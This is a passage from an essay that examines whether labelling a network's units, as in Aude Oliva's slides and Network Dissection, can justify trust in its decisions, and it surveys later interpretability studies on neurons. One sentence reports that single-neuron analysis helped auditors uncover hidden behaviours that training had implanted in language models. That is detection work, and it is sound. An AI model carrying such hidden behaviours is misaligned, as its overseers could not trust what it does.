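In these remarks, Oliva claims that the brain is a useful source of ideas and comparisons, but she doesn't argue that a brain-like system is safer to rely on. Even if brain science helps engineers build better systems, a network that sees the way people do could share their blind spots.

### From 2023 to 2026

The title of a January 2023 event comes closest to the subject of trust. The MIT Technology Licensing Office (2023) advertised a conversation between Oliva and Kevin Hogan, one of its officers, on the "strength and fragility" of AI. The topics included data bias and the interpretability of AI's output. Oliva was therefore willing to discuss AI's weaknesses in public, but we can't tell from an advance notice which ones she thought serious.

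At the open day that spring, she included trustworthy AI in her survey of the lab's research and left the session on it to Torralba and IBM's Aleksandra Mojsilovic. Her most definite remark was about access to large models. She said that graduate students at the lab could use its computing cluster, and that she wasn't worried about students who couldn't, because they would shrink the model and "come up with a solution that's publishable." She was more optimistic than Cox, who later complained about how far industry dominates the field. She is probably right that students will find something to publish, but her answer is weaker on questions of trust, because a student who tests a small copy may learn little about how the full-sized commercial system fails.

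In October 2023, Oliva gave a keynote in Tokyo on generative AI and society. Her abstract, in the MIT Industrial Liaison Program's *2023 MIT Startup Showcase in Tokyo* (2023), begins with "practical and societal challenges" that grow as people use the technology more. It then lists applications, including "responsible AI", climate, health care, and both "dispelling" and "creating" misinformation. She planned to discuss what makes a generative model suitable for a given use. This is a sensible way to approach trust, since a model that is good enough for brainstorming may be useless for diagnosis. She also joined a round table, but the programme doesn't record what was said there.

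No remarks by Oliva on trust from 2024 or 2025 have been found. When the lab changed its name in April 2026, the announcement, as reported by Sazinsky, quoted her as saying that the lab's "true measure" was the "transformation of a field", and that the new lab would "advance a trusted collaboration". "Trusted" here describes the relationship between MIT and IBM. The passage about AI systems that need reliability and transparency is the institutions' own text, not part of her quotation.

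Oliva does not discuss regulation, loss of control over AI, or the dangers of systems more capable than people in any of these slides, quotations or abstracts. She lists human oversight on her Vienna slide, but as one of the expert group's requirements. So few of her words are on record that her silence on these subjects does not show what she thinks about them.

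## Can labelling a network's units justify trust in its decisions?

Oliva's slides from 2018 and 2019 give one worked example of an understandable decision, in which a video network classified a clip as "washing dishes" when the correct label was "brushing". Beside the error, Oliva listed five of the network's units and their labels: bathroom, kitchen, house, bathroom again, and person.

The example is presumably meant to show that the network detected the room and the person but not the action. People usually brush their teeth in bathrooms and wash dishes in kitchens, and the network seems to have based its answer on the kitchen. An engineer who believed this could add training clips of people brushing their teeth in other rooms. But the slide's text gives no evidence that the kitchen unit caused the error.

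It doesn't name the model or the method either. The model was probably one that Oliva's team had trained on the Moments in Time clips, with unit labels from Network Dissection. In the 2019 version, Oliva put the example right after a slide headed "Dissecting Artificial Networks". The highest unit number is 1978, which fits the 2,048 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. In *Moments in Time Dataset*, Monfort, Andonian and colleagues (2018) trained this standard image network on the clips. The match isn't certain, because their paper doesn't contain the example and it explains predictions with heatmaps instead of unit labels.

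Their results do make the slide's lesson believable. The best network given only still frames classified 27.2% of clips correctly with its top prediction, compared with 0.3% by chance. The best single model that also used changes over time reached 29.5%, and the better of two models given only motion reached 15.7%. So most of these networks' accuracy came from how a scene looked. They did well on bowling and surfing, which happen in distinctive places, and badly on slipping and plugging, which can happen almost anywhere.

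### How a unit gets its label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, began with a collection of images in which people had marked 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. The concepts were scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The method then takes each unit in turn:

1. Run every image through the network and record how active the unit is at each position.
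2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, and keep the regions above it.
3. Enlarge those regions to the size of the image and compare them with the regions people marked for each concept.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap score, provided the score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union, the number of pixels the two regions share divided by the number of pixels in either region. Boggust and colleagues later used it for heatmaps, but here it is calculated over the whole collection of images.

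Suppose a unit's active region covers 1,000 pixels, the marked lamps cover 800, and the two share 300. Together they cover 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the score is 300/1,500 = 0.2. That is a strong match by the method's standards, since only especially good detectors, such as those for buses and aeroplanes in the best networks, scored above 0.25.

The threshold is much easier to reach. With regions of the same sizes, 70 shared pixels would be enough, and the unit would count as a lamp detector even though 93% of its active region lay outside any lamp. Part of this mismatch arises because a unit's activity map is much coarser than the image. Bau and colleagues also found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the method to compare networks, but gives less assurance about what an individual unit, such as unit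 867, does.

The researchers asked people to look at 15 image patches that strongly activated a unit and vote on whether the unit's label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, these raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These percentages cover only the units whose meaning people could agree on, 194 of 256 in the last layer. So about 138 units, a little over half of that layer, had a recognisable meaning and a label from the method that raters accepted.

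The vocabulary contained no actions, so the method could not have labelled a unit "brushing" even if the network had one. The list of rooms on Oliva's slide may therefore reflect the vocabulary as much as the network. Oliva's team fixed this later in 2019 in *Multi-Moments in Time* (Monfort, Pan and colleagues, 2019). They added images with boxes drawn around visible actions, and could then identify units for actions such as jogging.

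They also gave over half of the million or so clips more than one label, because a network is marked wrong when it correctly names an action that isn't listed. Some apparent errors in the earlier data were therefore correct answers, though "washing dishes" would probably be wrong for a clip set in a bathroom.

### Are the units special?

A sceptic could object that, with 1,197 concepts available, almost any pattern of activity will match one. Bau and colleagues tested a version of this objection by mixing the units together.

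A simple layer might have two units, one for dogs and one for cars, with activities d and c. Rotating them by 45 degrees replaces these activities with (d + c)/√2 and (d − c)/√2. Each new unit depends on both dogs and cars, so neither has a clean label, but no information is lost because the next layer can undo the rotation exactly. The researchers applied a random rotation to AlexNet's 256 units in the same way. The number of distinct concepts the method found fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if readable concepts lay in every direction.

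This is good evidence that training had put concepts into individual units, and that the labels weren't just chance matches from a long vocabulary. It also shows why labels can't be used to judge performance. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet's upper layers on the original units and on rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, although the original units were far more readable. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% while making the units much less readable.

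Labels can also go out of date. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and retrained it to recognise places. Only 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer still detected the same concept. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. A hospital that relied on unit labels for its X-ray network would need to repeat the labelling after every update.

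### From a label to a cause

Zhou and colleagues later used labelled units to explain individual predictions, as Oliva's slide does. But a label only records what tends to be in the picture when a unit is active, not how the unit's activity affects the answer. The kitchen unit might have made the network more likely to answer "washing dishes", or the network might have given the same answer without it.

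The slide does not include the obvious test, which is to switch off the kitchen unit and run the clip again. If the answer changed to "brushing", that would support the explanation. If it stayed the same, either the kitchen unit was irrelevant or other units were carrying the same information. Morcos and Barrett were already studying image networks by switching off units at DeepMind in the year of Oliva's first slide (*Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, 2018).

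More recent experiments have examined language models, whose units researchers usually call neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied an open model called Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For each piece of text, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in the model's specialised sub-networks. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so its predictions depended mostly on a small, strongly active minority of neurons.

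They then tested descriptions of single units in a way that Network Dissection never did. They switched a unit off, measured the damage, and put back activity that another model had predicted from the written description alone. When the unit was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Passing this test is far better evidence for a description than a rater's vote that a phrase suits some pictures, because it shows that the description captures much of what the unit contributes.

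Explaining a whole decision is harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many units. Most of these units had meanings related to the fact, so the explanation was readable but spread across many units. If video networks are similar, five units are probably too few to explain why one answered "washing dishes".

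### One unit, several concepts

The best-known objection to unit labels is that a unit may respond to unrelated things. One unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Zhou and colleagues noticed another that responded to white oval shapes and to jets. Network Dissection keeps only the top label even when several concepts pass the threshold, which hides such cases. *PURE* (2024) addresses the problem in image networks by tracing the different circuits that feed a unit and splitting it into several "virtual" units with one concept each.

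For years, many researchers thought the problem was fundamental. They believed that a network with more concepts than units packs unrelated concepts together, which makes studying single units nearly hopeless. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. He had helped find the original evidence for packing and now thinks researchers misread it.

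Cammarata treats each unit's positive and negative activity as separate halves, and estimates that roughly 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. Much of what looked like a jumble of concepts had grown from one concept into related ones. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

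Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include, and the essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They examined both what activates a unit and what the unit adds to the model's output, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One of their units is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the word "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automatic description of what activated the unit didn't mention John.

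Although that example supports studying single units, it counts against labels like those on Oliva's slide. Network Dissection labels a unit by what activates it, and the John unit shows that such a label can be badly wrong about the unit's function.

There are also doubts about how far the 2026 findings extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more units, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those units had a perfect label, nobody could read a list that long, so people would need software to summarise it and a way to check the summary.

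testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would still hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and for patterns the model has never met. I think this is the most important open question for trust, since people most need an explanation when a system does something unexpected.

### What labels can do for a user

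Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that an explanation may seem convincing without explaining anything. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparently meaningful brain activity. Several popular methods for explaining networks similarly produce plausible results for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a definite alternative. The rotation experiment did this for unit labels in general, but nobody has done it for the five labels on Oliva's slide.

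A plausible list of unit labels could make people more confident in a network without making the network more accurate or making people better at judging its answers. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to accept or reject a network's answers, with and without the labels, and count the mistakes. The Network Dissection raters had the easier task of judging whether a phrase suited some image patches, and did not have to decide whether the network was right.

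In Freethink's *Can humans figure out how deep learning AI thinks?*, Anh Nguyen, a computer scientist who built a tool for viewing single units, said this kind of dissection is most useful to developers. A doctor looking at a tumour would struggle to use so much detail.

Labels can be very useful to developers looking for faults. Suppose an engineer finds a unit in the X-ray network that responds to the tag one hospital prints in the corner of its images, and switching the unit off changes the diagnoses. The engineer then has a strong reason to distrust the network. Finding no such unit is a much weaker reason to trust it, because the labelling vocabulary may lack the right concept or the information may be spread over many units.

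Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single units in language models helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added. The units also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer who only wants to catch harmful text should therefore probably train a classifier, even though the units are easier to understand.

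### The same method, applied to brains

Oliva has since helped apply these techniques to the human brain. In *BrainExplore* (2025), Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, including Oliva and Torralba, searched brain scans of eight people for interpretable visual concepts. Each person had viewed about 10,000 photographs while a scanner recorded activity in some 40,000 voxels, the small blocks into which it divides the brain.

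The researchers broke the activity in each brain region into patterns that combine many voxels. For a sample of these patterns, they collected the photographs that evoked each one most strongly and had a language model suggest what the photographs had in common. This gave them a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. They then scored every pattern by how consistently its top photographs showed each concept. The patterns they found included ones for open mouths, bent knees and hands holding objects.

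On average, 86 of the concepts matched at least one single voxel with a score above 0.5, while the best combination of methods found matching patterns for 250. Mixing AlexNet's units had made them less readable, but the two results aren't directly comparable because each voxel already pools the activity of many brain cells. The figure of 250 also depended on a network that predicted how each brain would respond to 120,000 more photographs. Without those predictions, it was 105. To guard against a dead-salmon result, the researchers checked their findings on real scans that they had not used to interpret the patterns.

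Even so, more than 80% of the concepts had no good match. The matches are also correlations, like the labels in Network Dissection. The researchers could not switch off a pattern in a volunteer's brain to see what that person could no longer recognise.
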